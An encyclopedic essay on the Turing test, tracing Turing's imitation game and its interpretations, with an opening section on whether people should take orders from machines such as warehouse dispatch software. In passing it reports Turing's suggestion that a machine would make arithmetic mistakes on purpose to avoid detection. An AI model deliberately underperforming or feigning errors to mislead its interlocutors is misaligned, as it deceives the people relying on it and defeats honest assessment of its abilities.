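# The Turing test as a criterion for machine thinking, and why it is set aside when discussing machine command

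## Whether machines think and whether they may command people

The Turing test is a way of judging whether a machine thinks. A judge holds a conversation, usually typed, and has to tell a machine from a human. The test descends from a game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?" Philosophers have argued ever since about what passing the test would prove.

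Machine command is a separate subject from machine thinking, and a more practical one. It means that a machine directs people by giving orders that others expect them to follow. Something close to it already happens in ordinary workplaces. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in Germany and Spain, and according to its *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, 4% of the German workers and 11% of the Spanish ones follow automated instructions or directions at work. The Centre classes this as "algorithmic management", which it defines as the use of computer-programmed procedures, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to coordinate labour in an organisation.

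Both subjects have become topical mostly because of language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. It writes by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text so far. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it replies to questions and carries out instructions, as chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do.

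We may not need to decide whether a machine thinks before asking whether anybody should take orders from it. That depends on what "thinks" means and on what exactly the machine does to people when it directs them.

### Four things that "thinking" can mean

*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an AI textbook of the early 2000s, compares "Can machines think?" with asking whether machines can fly or swim. Most people say that machines can fly, because aeroplanes do, but that they can't swim, although submarines move through water. The answers differ because of how English speakers use the two verbs, not because of the engineering (Russian speakers use their word for swimming for ships too). English speakers have not yet settled on a meaning for "think" that covers machines, so asking whether a machine thinks could mean at least four things.

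One question is whether a machine solves problems, and machines have done so for decades. The same chapter describes a program that had graded millions of essays for a business school entrance exam since 1999. It agreed with human graders 97% of the time, about as often as two human graders agree with each other.

Another question is whether the machine understands what words mean, rather than just producing the right ones. The essay grader produced the right marks, but that doesn't show that it understood any sentence in the essays. According to the chapter, a first guess about the mental process behind a behaviour is often wrong. Philosophers ask a related technical question about what they call intentionality, which is whether a machine's supposed beliefs are about anything in the world.

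Someone might instead be asking whether the machine is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor whose 1949 speech Turing answered, required consciousness when he said that a machine would have to write its sonnet because of emotions it felt. People can be conscious without understanding. For example, a traveller with toothache in a country whose language she doesn't speak feels the pain but understands nothing the dentist tells her.

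In the last, moral sense, a machine thinks if it has a mind that matters for its own sake, so that people could wrong the machine itself and not only its owner. Many people would tie this to consciousness, particularly the capacity to suffer. Whether a being is conscious is still a separate question from how people ought to treat it. Skill at solving problems is a poor guide to either, since a newborn child solves almost no problems and understands no words but matters morally as much as anyone.

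### A warehouse and a battlefield

In the first of two cases, a dispatch program tells a warehouse worker which shelf to go to. She reads the location off a handheld scanner, walks there, and scans the item. The scanner then shows the next location.

Software already directs people's work in warehouses. *Humans in Digitalised Logistics* (Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of warehouses at nine companies in Belgium, Poland and the United Kingdom, which included interviews with 152 people inside them. Every warehouse used a management system that matches data on the goods with data on the workers, sequences the tasks and assigns them through scanners, headsets or screens. One worker in a Belgian automobile warehouse complained that the system picks the route for speed and ignores weight, so people lift heavier loads than they need to. The study also found that AI did not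 prominently affect the work in these warehouses, so the software that assigns the tasks can be quite ordinary. It solves a routing problem, and few people would say it thinks in any other sense.

In the second case, which is hypothetical, a battlefield program tells a squad to advance. Breaking Defense, a military news site, says that people already take military advice "or even orders" from machines to some extent. Its example is Aegis, the air and missile defence system on dozens of US Navy warships, which recommends which targets to shoot down and with which weapons. The site adds that Aegis rigidly executes algorithms that people wrote in advance and is not AI. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, has a broader concern. He argues that if armed forces automate their decision-making, AI will become an actor in war in its own right, perhaps without anyone having chosen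 that. He calls this the "AI commander" problem.

A recommendation to a ship's crew falls short of an order to infantry. In their 2021 law article, *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard raise the question of whether an AI with a body could give an order to a human combatant, but they mostly discuss the reverse problem of when such a machine should refuse an order.

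The cases differ in how much harm a mistake can do. If the dispatch program is wrong, the worker has a wasted walk or a sore back, whereas a mistake by the battlefield program may kill people in the squad or in front of it.

### Advice, orders, control and authority

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes noticed that commands and advice use the same words, "do this", and he distinguished them by the reason given. An adviser points to some benefit for the hearer, while a commander speaks "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Hobbes concluded that nobody can be obliged to follow advice, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignored it.

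The text on the scanner, "Aisle 14, shelf 3", doesn't by itself show whether it is advice or an order. It would be advice if the worker had asked the program for the shortest route and were free to ignore the answer. An order carries an expectation that she will follow it because someone or something gave it, and not only because it is good advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), an entry that deals mainly with the authority of states, draws a similar distinction. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a directive gives its hearer a reason to act, and many theorists hold that a person obeys only if she acts because she was told to. A rough test is to imagine that the worker is sure shelf 5 would be the better choice. She can go to shelf 5 if the program was advising her, but if it was giving her an order, she still has a reason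 to go to shelf 3.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research among Amazon warehouse workers, including 16 interviews. Scanners record what each worker handles and how long she takes between items, and the system uses this to calculate her "rate", the number of tasks she completes in an hour. In the workers' online discussions, the standard for a new picker was a little over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Workers who fall short may be disciplined or even lose their jobs. Under those conditions, an instruction to go to the next shelf is more than a suggestion. The expectation that the worker will comply comes from the company, which sets the rate and can dismiss her, while the program supplies the shelf number and the record.

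Physical control bypasses the hearer's decision. Grimal and Pollard give the example of an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose without needing the pilot to obey when the pilot has let the wing meet the air at too steep an angle. They also note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's whole 737 Max fleet in 2019, so physical control is not necessarily safer than command. Aegis also acts without needing anyone to obey when an overwhelmed crew switches it to automatic and it fires the interceptors itself. Some machinery falls between physical control and command. In the more automated warehouses that Zanoni and colleagues visited, the bins travel to the worker, and the equipment sets her pace. She could refuse to pick, but nobody has exactly ordered her to hurry.

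Legitimate authority is the right to give orders that others have a duty to follow. De facto command is command that people obey, whether or not anyone had the right to give it. A hijacker, for example, has de facto command of an aeroplane. Legitimate authority also has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a manager whose authority covers an employee's duties at work. His directive may override her opinion that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not her objection that the task is dangerous. By the same reasoning, the worker with the scanner would have no excuse for refusing an order because a shelf is out of the way, but might have a good one if the load would injure the worker's back.

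The same distinctions apply to the squad. The program might map the enemy's positions and recommend an advance, or it might order one. It might also drive the vehicle forward with the soldiers inside. Whether it has any right to do these things is a separate question, which the soldiers' obedience would not settle.

### Two questions that come apart

Whether a machine thinks and whether a person should do as it says are different questions. Three terms are useful for working out whether the answer to one depends on the answer to the other.

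Much of the dispute over the Turing test is about whether passing it is a sufficient condition for intelligence, a necessary condition, or only evidence. A sufficient condition guarantees something that may also occur without it. Heavy rain is sufficient for a wet pavement, but a burst pipe can wet it too. A necessary condition is one without which the thing cannot occur. A petrol car needs petrol to run, but it won't run on a full tank if the battery is flat. Evidence only makes something more likely. A light in the neighbour's window suggests that he is at home, but he may have gone out and left it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* takes Turing to have claimed only that a machine's success would be good grounds for crediting it with intelligence. On that reading, he never claimed that conversation is necessary for intelligence. Other people use the test's name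 for the stronger idea of a logically sufficient condition.

If a stranger walks into the warehouse and tells the worker to go to shelf 9, she has no duty to go, even though he solves problems, understands what he is saying, is conscious and matters morally. Thinking in all four senses is therefore not enough for a right to give orders.

The dispatch program suggests that a machine need not itself think to command people. As far as anyone can tell, the program understands nothing, yet on an ordinary day a warehouse worker should still go where it sends her, because that is her job. One could reply that the program only passes on the employer's orders, much as a traffic light passes on the law's, and that the people behind both of them think. That seems right about the warehouse. It is harder to accept on the battlefield if the program picks the moment to advance and no officer has made that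 decision. An officer did presumably decide to put the program in charge, which may or may not be enough to make the order to advance the officer's own.

The four senses of "thinking" would also bear on command in different ways, if they bear on it at all. Hobbes's definition of command requires a will, so one could argue that a program without a will never gives orders and only displays sentences in the imperative. Understanding seems to bear more on how good the orders are than on whether they are orders. A program that doesn't grasp what "wounded" means might send the squad forward at a terrible moment, although a long record of sound instructions could reassure the soldiers about that without settling whether the program understands. Moral importance seems the least connected of the four, since people owe a newborn child a great deal but not obedience. None of this yet shows whether the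 question of command depends on the question of thought.

### Settling a question, assuming an answer, showing that it does not matter

A woman waiting for a parcel wants to plan her day. She can call the courier to find out when it will come. She can assume it will come before noon and see what that leaves for the afternoon. Or she may realize that she will be home until evening anyway, so the delivery time doesn't matter.

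Someone who plans as if a parcel will come before noon is assuming something for the sake of argument. She grants a claim without proof to see what follows from it. This is easy and legitimate, but every conclusion she draws depends on the assumption. Showing that the question does not matter takes more work, because she has to consider both answers and reach the same conclusion from each. Even then, she has shown only that it does not matter for one purpose. For example, whether submarines "swim" makes no difference to the engineers who design them, but it would matter under a harbour by-law that bans swimming.

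According to *Philosophical Foundations*, most AI researchers don't mind whether others call a program real intelligence or a simulation, as long as it works. That is sensible for people whose purpose is to build the program. The warehouse worker and the squad have a different purpose, so they would need a separate argument for being equally unconcerned.

Grimal and Pollard move from one sense of thinking to another. Their central proposition is that future machines will have enough decision-making capability to count, at first sight, as "conscious", though a footnote acknowledges a much wider debate about robot sentience. But decision-making capability is the ability to solve problems, which is different from consciousness. It is also unclear why their proposal needs consciousness. The machine they propose would keep checking its target, weigh the likely harm, and check whether revenge or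 self-preservation lay behind a human's order. These are difficult problems, but a machine that felt nothing might solve them as well as one that did. The proposal could then do without the word "conscious"; otherwise, it rests on a premise far harder to establish than a machine's skill at checking targets.

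## The imitation game and what Turing claimed for it

At the start of his 1950 paper, Turing considered defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use the words. He rejected this approach because it would let an opinion poll settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He replaced that question with the question of how well a machine would do at a guessing game, which he considered closely related and much less ambiguous.

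### The man, the woman and the interrogator

The imitation game starts with three people and no machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and asks questions to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about his hair, he might say that it is shingled, a short cut that women wore, with the longest strands about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the other player is lying, but this won't help much, because the man can say the same.

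Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's place. He replaces "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play.

The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter link between the rooms, so that their voices don't reveal which is the man and which is the woman. When a machine plays, typing also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he didn't want to penalise it for failing to "shine in beauty competitions", any more than he would penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag about their looks or strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

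Typed questions can still cover almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the player says it never could write poetry), sets a small chess problem, and asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the player answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he writes that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

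### Which machines may play

Turing first wanted to admit machines built by any engineering technique, including machines whose builders couldn't explain how they worked, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. But these conditions would have admitted a complete person grown from a single skin cell, which biologists might one day achieve, and he didn't think anyone would call this "constructing a thinking machine". So he admitted only digital computers, which had started the public argument about thinking machines.

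He thought this restriction only looked drastic. A digital computer moves from one distinct state to another by following stored instructions. With enough storage and speed and the right program, a single digital computer can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, a property Turing called universality. This let him restate his question again, asking whether one particular computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play the machine's part satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". The problem then becomes mainly one of programming.

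Turing admitted, however, that the nervous system certainly doesn't work through distinct states, but he argued that the interrogator couldn't exploit this difference. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answers. But if the interrogator asked both for the value of pi, the computer could pick at random from 3.12 to 3.16, choosing 3.14 most often, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this example shows the argument holds in general, and one calculating machine is weak evidence about brains. The doubt affects Turing's confidence that computers would succeed more than it affects the game. The encyclopedia adds that if the game is a good test for computers, it should be equally good for animals,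 aliens or any other kind of machine.

Turing also estimated how much storage and programming the game would require. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then teach it.

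### A woman or a human being

Commentators disagree about whom the machine has to imitate. If it simply takes the man's place, the other player is still a woman, and the machine has to pass for a woman. Some commentators, including Sterrett and Traiger, read the test that way. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, thinks Turing probably did not intend this. He points to the paper's later wording, in which a man plays the other part, and to two radio broadcasts. In 1951 Turing spoke of imitating a brain, and in 1952 he said that the machine has to "pretend to be a man".

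The examples in the 1950 paper also support Copeland, since none of the questions about sonnets, sums and chess is about being a woman. Turing even assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. This evidence isn't conclusive, because writers in 1950 often used "man" for any human being, and it's not always clear which sense Turing meant.

On Copeland's reading, the original game is still needed because it provides the baseline. Experimenters would count how often a man passes for a woman and then see whether a computer passes for a human as often. The comparison is slightly odd, since passing for a woman and passing for a human are different tasks and one may be much harder than the other. The best argument for the woman reading seems to be that it avoids this problem, because the man and the machine would both be trying to pass for a woman.

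Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that the dispute disappears once we stop looking for a single official version. He counts four pairings of players in Turing's paper: a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with another machine, and a machine with a man. He thinks Turing varied them deliberately, as physicists vary the conditions of an imagined experiment, to show that a digital computer could imitate any type of player.

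Gonçalves also suggests that Turing put a genuine woman beside the impostor in response to Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who wanted a machine to feel the emotions in its sonnet. In the same 1949 lecture, Jefferson linked peculiarities of animal behaviour to sex hormones. He said that an artificial tortoise might fool a credulous person, but another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves notes that such a player appears only in the 1950 version of the game. His theory is plausible, and Turing did read and mark a copy of the lecture, but the evidence is circumstantial because Turing quotes Jefferson on sonnets and never mentions the tortoise.

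### Three standards on 100 sessions

Turing's paper contains two different answers to how often a machine must fool people to do well, and people who discuss the test often have a third, stricter one in mind. The three are easier to tell apart with an example of 100 sessions, each with one machine, one human and one interrogator who has to say which is which.

One standard requires the machine to fool interrogators as often as the man does. Experimenters first run 100 sessions of the original game to get the man's score. If he fools the interrogator in 35 of them, the machine has to do so in 35 too. Turing never says what the man's score would be, so the standard has no fixed number. If the man fools the interrogator in only 15 sessions, a machine that succeeds in 20 meets the standard.

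Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The often-quoted 30% comes from this forecast, which implies that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time. Many people have since treated that figure as a pass mark, although Turing didn't call it one.

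The strictest standard is conversational indistinguishability, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance. Guessing at random, they would be right in about 50 of the 100 sessions, so a machine that fools 30 interrogators falls well short.

The table shows how four machines would fare if the man had fooled interrogators in 35 sessions.

| Times the machine fools the interrogator, out of 100 | Matches the man (35) | Meets the forecast (at least 30) | Indistinguishable (about 50) |
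|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | No | No |
| 32 | No | Yes | No |
| 37 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One hundred sessions is a small sample. Coin tossing gives 40 to 60 right answers about 96% of the time, so 55 right answers wouldn't show that interrogators can tell the difference. The forecast is hard to test for the same reason. If interrogators have a 75% chance of being right, they will still get 70 or fewer right in about 15% of such trials by chance. Turing didn't say how many sessions he wanted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably assumes that the number would have to be fairly large.

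A machine could also fool interrogators too often to be strictly indistinguishable from the human. If they took it for the human in 70 sessions out of 100, it would meet every minimum in the table, and they would not have reliably identified it as the machine. But they would be detecting some difference between the players and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

### Chess in 1948 and a jury in 1952

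Turing had described a smaller version of the game, using chess instead of conversation, two years earlier in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, explains that a judge plays chess against another person and against a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper, doing the work of a computer. Turing said he had carried out a less idealised form of this experiment, and that the judge "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing".

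Chess was convenient because players can exchange moves without eyes or limbs. In 1948 Turing already thought that learning languages would be more impressive, as "the most human of these activities", but he worried that it depended too much on the senses and movement. According to Gonçalves, critics changed his mind. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, dismissed chess because people can write down its rules and a machine can therefore follow them. Jefferson held that speech separates humans from other animals. Conversation doesn't follow fixed rules, so success at it would be harder for either man to dismiss.

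The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the single interrogator. The jurors, who should not be experts on machines, judge many times, and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them, though Turing didn't say how large.

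This version seems to drop the side-by-side comparison, so the 50% mark from the game with two hidden players no longer applies. To be indistinguishable from people, the machine would have to be called human about as often as they are. Suppose jurors say "human" in 60 out of 100 interviews with the machine and in 90 out of 100 interviews with real people. The machine has taken in a considerable proportion of the jury, but the jurors can plainly tell the two apart.

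Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* gives more of the rules from the broadcast. The jurors may ask anything, and their questions don't have to be real questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions". The machine may use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". Turing also made a new prediction, that it would be "at least 100 years" (2052 at the earliest) before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

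That can be consistent with the fifty years of the 1950 paper, because fooling 30% of average interrogators for five minutes is much easier than standing up to unrestricted questioning. IEEE Spectrum calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000, which is fair if passing means more than fooling that share of interrogators for five minutes. Turing may also have grown more cautious after the paper, since a BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for it had made him so.

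### What Turing did not claim

Turing never claimed that a machine has to pass the test in order to think. He himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and lose the game for that reason. Likewise, if a man tried to pass for a computer, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, even though he thinks. Turing called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that if a machine does play well, "we need not be troubled by this objection". His claim therefore covers only machines that succeed, and failing is only weak evidence that a machine does not think.

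He also didn't claim to have answered the original question, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If "Can machines think?" has no meaning, no result in any game can show that the answer is yes. But Turing also says we can't altogether abandon the question, because people will disagree about whether his substitute is a good one. He then spends the longest part of the paper on nine objections to thinking machines, under the heading "Contrary Views on the Main Question".

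The most natural explanation is that Turing found the question meaningless as people then used the words, and expected their use to change. He predicted that by the end of the century one would be able "to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, defends him differently, saying that he answers the objections through the game and so never takes up the original question directly. That fits several of his replies. For example, when critics say that machines can't make mistakes, he answers that a machine could make them to win the game. It fits his reply to the theologians less well, since there he argues that God could give a soul to an elephant, without referring to the game.

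Turing did not claim to have proved anything about what computers would achieve. He admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and described two of his analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He didn't think anyone had to solve the mysteries of consciousness first.

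### What the test was for

Turing said in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." He called the game a "criterion" and allowed that a thinking machine might lose, which would be impossible if thinking were the same thing as winning. People have nonetheless often described the test as a definition of thinking. Copeland quotes three who did: the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French.

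Copeland considers success in the imitation game arguably sufficient for thinking but clearly not necessary. He adds that Turing needed it to be sufficient only for machines that could exist in the actual world. A definition of thinking would have to hold for every imaginable machine, so a purely imaginary machine that passed without thinking would refute the definition but not Turing's claim.

A more modest view is that success in the game is evidence of thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science associates this view with James Moor, who proposed it in 1976. Suppose engineers built a real machine that passed, then opened it up and found that it clearly didn't think. This would refute Copeland's view that passing is sufficient for thinking, but passing could still be good evidence that was misleading in this case.

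Turing's remarks support both readings. His statement that we needn't be troubled once a machine plays well sounds like a claim that success is enough. He was more careful in the 1952 broadcast, where he said that calling the game a test of whether the machine thinks would beg the question, and that it would be better to call the machines that pass "Grade A" machines. Whether a machine can pass was not the same question as whether it thinks, only "near enough for our present purpose". He would hardly have needed the "Grade A" label if he had believed that passing guaranteed thought. It therefore seems safer to read him as treating success as evidence of thought, at least in what he was prepared to say in public by 1952.

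Proudfoot thinks all this has the wrong focus, because the game examines the interrogator at least as much as the machine. She argues that if Turing had wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have given it a set of problems, without hiding the players or having one of them deceive anybody. She finds the explanation in "Intelligence as an emotional concept", a section at the end of the 1948 report. Turing writes there that how far we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties. Someone who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will be less inclined to see intelligence in it.

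Proudfoot concludes from this that Turing took intelligence to be a response-dependent concept, as some philosophers take colour to be. On such a view, being red consists in looking red to normal people in normal light. On her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game in the actual world. Like Copeland's, this is only a sufficient condition. But Copeland takes the interrogator's mistake to reveal something about the machine, whereas Proudfoot takes the interrogator's response to be part of what makes the machine intelligent.

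This would make intelligence a matter of opinion if any observer would do, so she requires the right sort of interrogator, working under the right conditions. Hiding the players removes prejudice against a machine's appearance. Including a human player counters the opposite bias, our readiness to see minds in things, because an interrogator who is too generous will be equally generous to both players. She also rejects the view she finds in Danziger, that a machine is intelligent once society perceives it as such, because that would settle the question by opinion poll, an approach Turing ridiculed.

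Proudfoot's account explains the odd design of the game better than its rivals do, but the 1948 passage is weaker support than she needs. Turing is writing about the extent to which "we regard" something as intelligent, and that can depend on our training even if its being intelligent does not. Peter Millican, whose objection Proudfoot discusses, reads the passage as a warning about such influences. She replies that the game can hardly be a warning against imagining intelligence in a machine when the machine succeeds only if somebody does. But success in the game can depend on somebody's impression without that impression being what makes the machine intelligent, just as an examiner's impression can decide who passes a French exam without being what makes the candidate good at French.

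Gonçalves sees the test mainly as a move in an argument. By 1949 Turing was facing opposition from Jefferson, Polanyi and the physicist Douglas Hartree, who insisted that computers could do only what their operators told them to. Gonçalves holds that Turing built the game out of concessions to these men. They said that language was the mark of a mind, so he made using language the task. He wanted to change how people thought about computers, and he had fun doing it. His friend Robin Gandy called the paper "propaganda" and remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud, sometimes with a giggle.

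This explains why the rules keep shifting and why Turing was so casual about details like the number of sessions. Gonçalves goes too far when he argues that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody has engineered it specifically to pass, and that no one has therefore ever held a real Turing test. He relies on a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically turned into something its makers had planned, but that remark is about what counts as genuine learning. In the 1950 paper Turing writes of a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes errors to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. He plainly hoped that the winning machine would have learned, but he didn't make this a rule.

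Turing may well have been teasing Jefferson and still have meant it when he said that the way to settle the matter was to wait fifty years and run the experiment. He gave a date, a percentage and a storage estimate in his forecast, and he had already tried the chess version on a real player.

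## The case for taking conversation as evidence of thought

The idea that conversation reveals a mind is three centuries older than Turing's paper. In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes asked how we could tell a real person from a machine with a human body. He could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cried out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he couldn't conceive of a machine that would give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do".

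Descartes argued that a machine needs a specific part for each thing it does, while reason is a "universal instrument" that works in all kinds of situations. A machine with one part for a touch on the arm and another for a touch on the shoulder would need more parts for every remark it might hear, and there is no limit to the remarks people can make. He proposed a second test, of actions, on the same grounds. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others because it had no part for them.

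Descartes left room for a little doubt. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, points out that Descartes called such a machine "morally" impossible, and that a later book explains the word. To be morally certain is to be sure enough for ordinary life. People who have never been to Rome, for example, don't doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been lying.

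Descartes held, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, that only things that think can answer whatever anyone says to them, and that no machine can do this. Turing roughly shared the first claim but expected the second to prove false. Scholars disagree about which claim Descartes would have dropped if he had met a talking machine. According to Abramson, John Cottingham's reading implies that he would have given up conversation as a test of thought. Keith Gunderson thought he would sooner have said that God had granted the inventor an extra soul to go with the invention.

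Turing probably knew about Descartes's test. Jefferson paraphrased it in his 1949 lecture, and Abramson found a heavy pencil line beside that passage in Turing's copy. Abramson concludes that the imitation game probably comes from Descartes. That seems too strong, because Turing had already described a chess version of the game in 1948, before the lecture. Descartes may have helped persuade him to replace chess with conversation.

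### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from conversation to thought runs as follows.

1. We credit other people with thought because of what they say and do.
2. A machine that passes the Turing test says the same kinds of things, in answer to equally searching questions.
3. If we have the same evidence in two cases, we should draw the same conclusion in both, unless we can point to a difference that matters.

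So we should either credit the machine with thought or point to the difference.

Premise 1 is plausible because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. If a colleague explains why a meeting should move to Thursday and then moves it, her words and actions are the sort of evidence we have that she thought about it. But the premise covers what people do as well as what they say, while a machine in the Turing test only types. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, proposed a "Total Turing Test" to close this gap, in which a robot would have to respond to everything that people respond to, not just text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a machine may need a robot's abilities to converse well, and that Harnad thinks this likely. The reply looks weaker now that chatbots without bodies converse fluently. But we credit people with thought when we know them only from their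 letters, so the gap may not matter much.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on how hard the interrogators try, and a few minutes of small talk wouldn't satisfy it. Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3, and about whether feeling, a living body or a human childhood is a difference that matters.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

Jefferson thought machines lacked feeling. A machine would have to feel the emotions in its sonnet, know that it had written the poem, and feel grief when its valves fused. Signalling grief would not be enough, since he considered that "an easy contrivance".

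The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds several ideas mixed together in Jefferson's passage, among them that nobody can be certain a machine thinks without being the machine, that a mind must be aware of itself, and that an intellect can't exist without desires and emotions. Abramson adds that Jefferson was inconsistent. Elsewhere in the lecture he endorsed Descartes's test and was confident that no computer would pass it, but in this passage he refused to accept a machine's words as evidence at all.

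Turing answered the objection that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind except one's own. Turing allowed that this might be the most logical view to hold, but it makes communicating ideas difficult. If two people, A and B, both held it, each would believe that he thinks and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

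Turing's reply, that by polite convention we assume everyone thinks, works better as a claim about reasons. The encyclopedia takes it that way, as the claim that we might have just as much reason to suppose that machines think as we have to suppose that other people do. Politeness can give us a reason to treat someone as a thinker without giving us any reason to believe that he is one. If we credited each other with minds only out of good manners, we could do the same for a machine without learning whether it thinks. A solipsist could accept the claim about reasons and still deny that machines or other people think, but Turing was sure that Jefferson didn't want to go that far.

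Turing then asked what Jefferson would say about a machine that could defend its sonnet in an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the sonnet begins by comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner gets the witness to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick in a way reminds one of Christmas, then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness doesn't think the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

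These answers draw on metre, what people find flattering, a novel and how general phrases work. Turing thought Jefferson's phrase "easy contrivance" suited something like a switch-operated recording of a person reading a sonnet, but it plainly doesn't suit a machine that can answer like this.

Jefferson had asked about feeling, but the examination tests understanding. The witness knows that people don't like being compared to winter, and it could know this without minding the comparison itself. The encyclopedia suggests that, given the right responses, we would naturally take a machine's words as evidence of pleasure, grief or anger. No doubt we would, but people also feel sorry for cartoon characters, which have no feelings.

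### Moor: evidence that later discoveries can outweigh

The philosopher James Moor defended the test as a source of evidence in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) and *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001). The later paper rejects the common view that the test is an operational definition. An operational definition equates a thing with the result of a procedure for measuring it, such as defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

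The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moor's example of a machine that passes the Turing test and then turns out to have had a person running it by remote control. Anyone would reconsider the verdict, which makes sense only if passing was evidence of thinking rather than what thinking consisted in. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that Turing said in 1952 that if he had to define thinking, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", which has nothing to do with conversation.

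If passing the test is evidence, it has to be evidence of something beyond the conversation itself. Abramson thinks that for Turing this was a kind of unpredictability. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see only "unimaginative donkey-work". From this and similar remarks, Abramson infers that a thinking machine, for Turing, must be able to surprise even someone who has its program, and that Turing expected any machine that passed to meet this condition. The evidence for this condition is thin, since Turing said only that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. The condition would also be strange, because a woman wouldn't stop thinking if a brain scientist learned to predict what she would say.

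### Dennett: how much a few questions can reach

Moor's account leaves open how good the evidence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (first published in 1985) that it is very good, provided nobody restricts the questions. He relied on his "quick-probe assumption" that anything able to pass the Turing test could also succeed at an indefinite number of other tasks. According to Abramson, Dennett looked for conditions in which this assumption would fail and concluded that they all involve illegitimate limits on the test. A rule confining the interrogator to questions about the weather would be one such limit.

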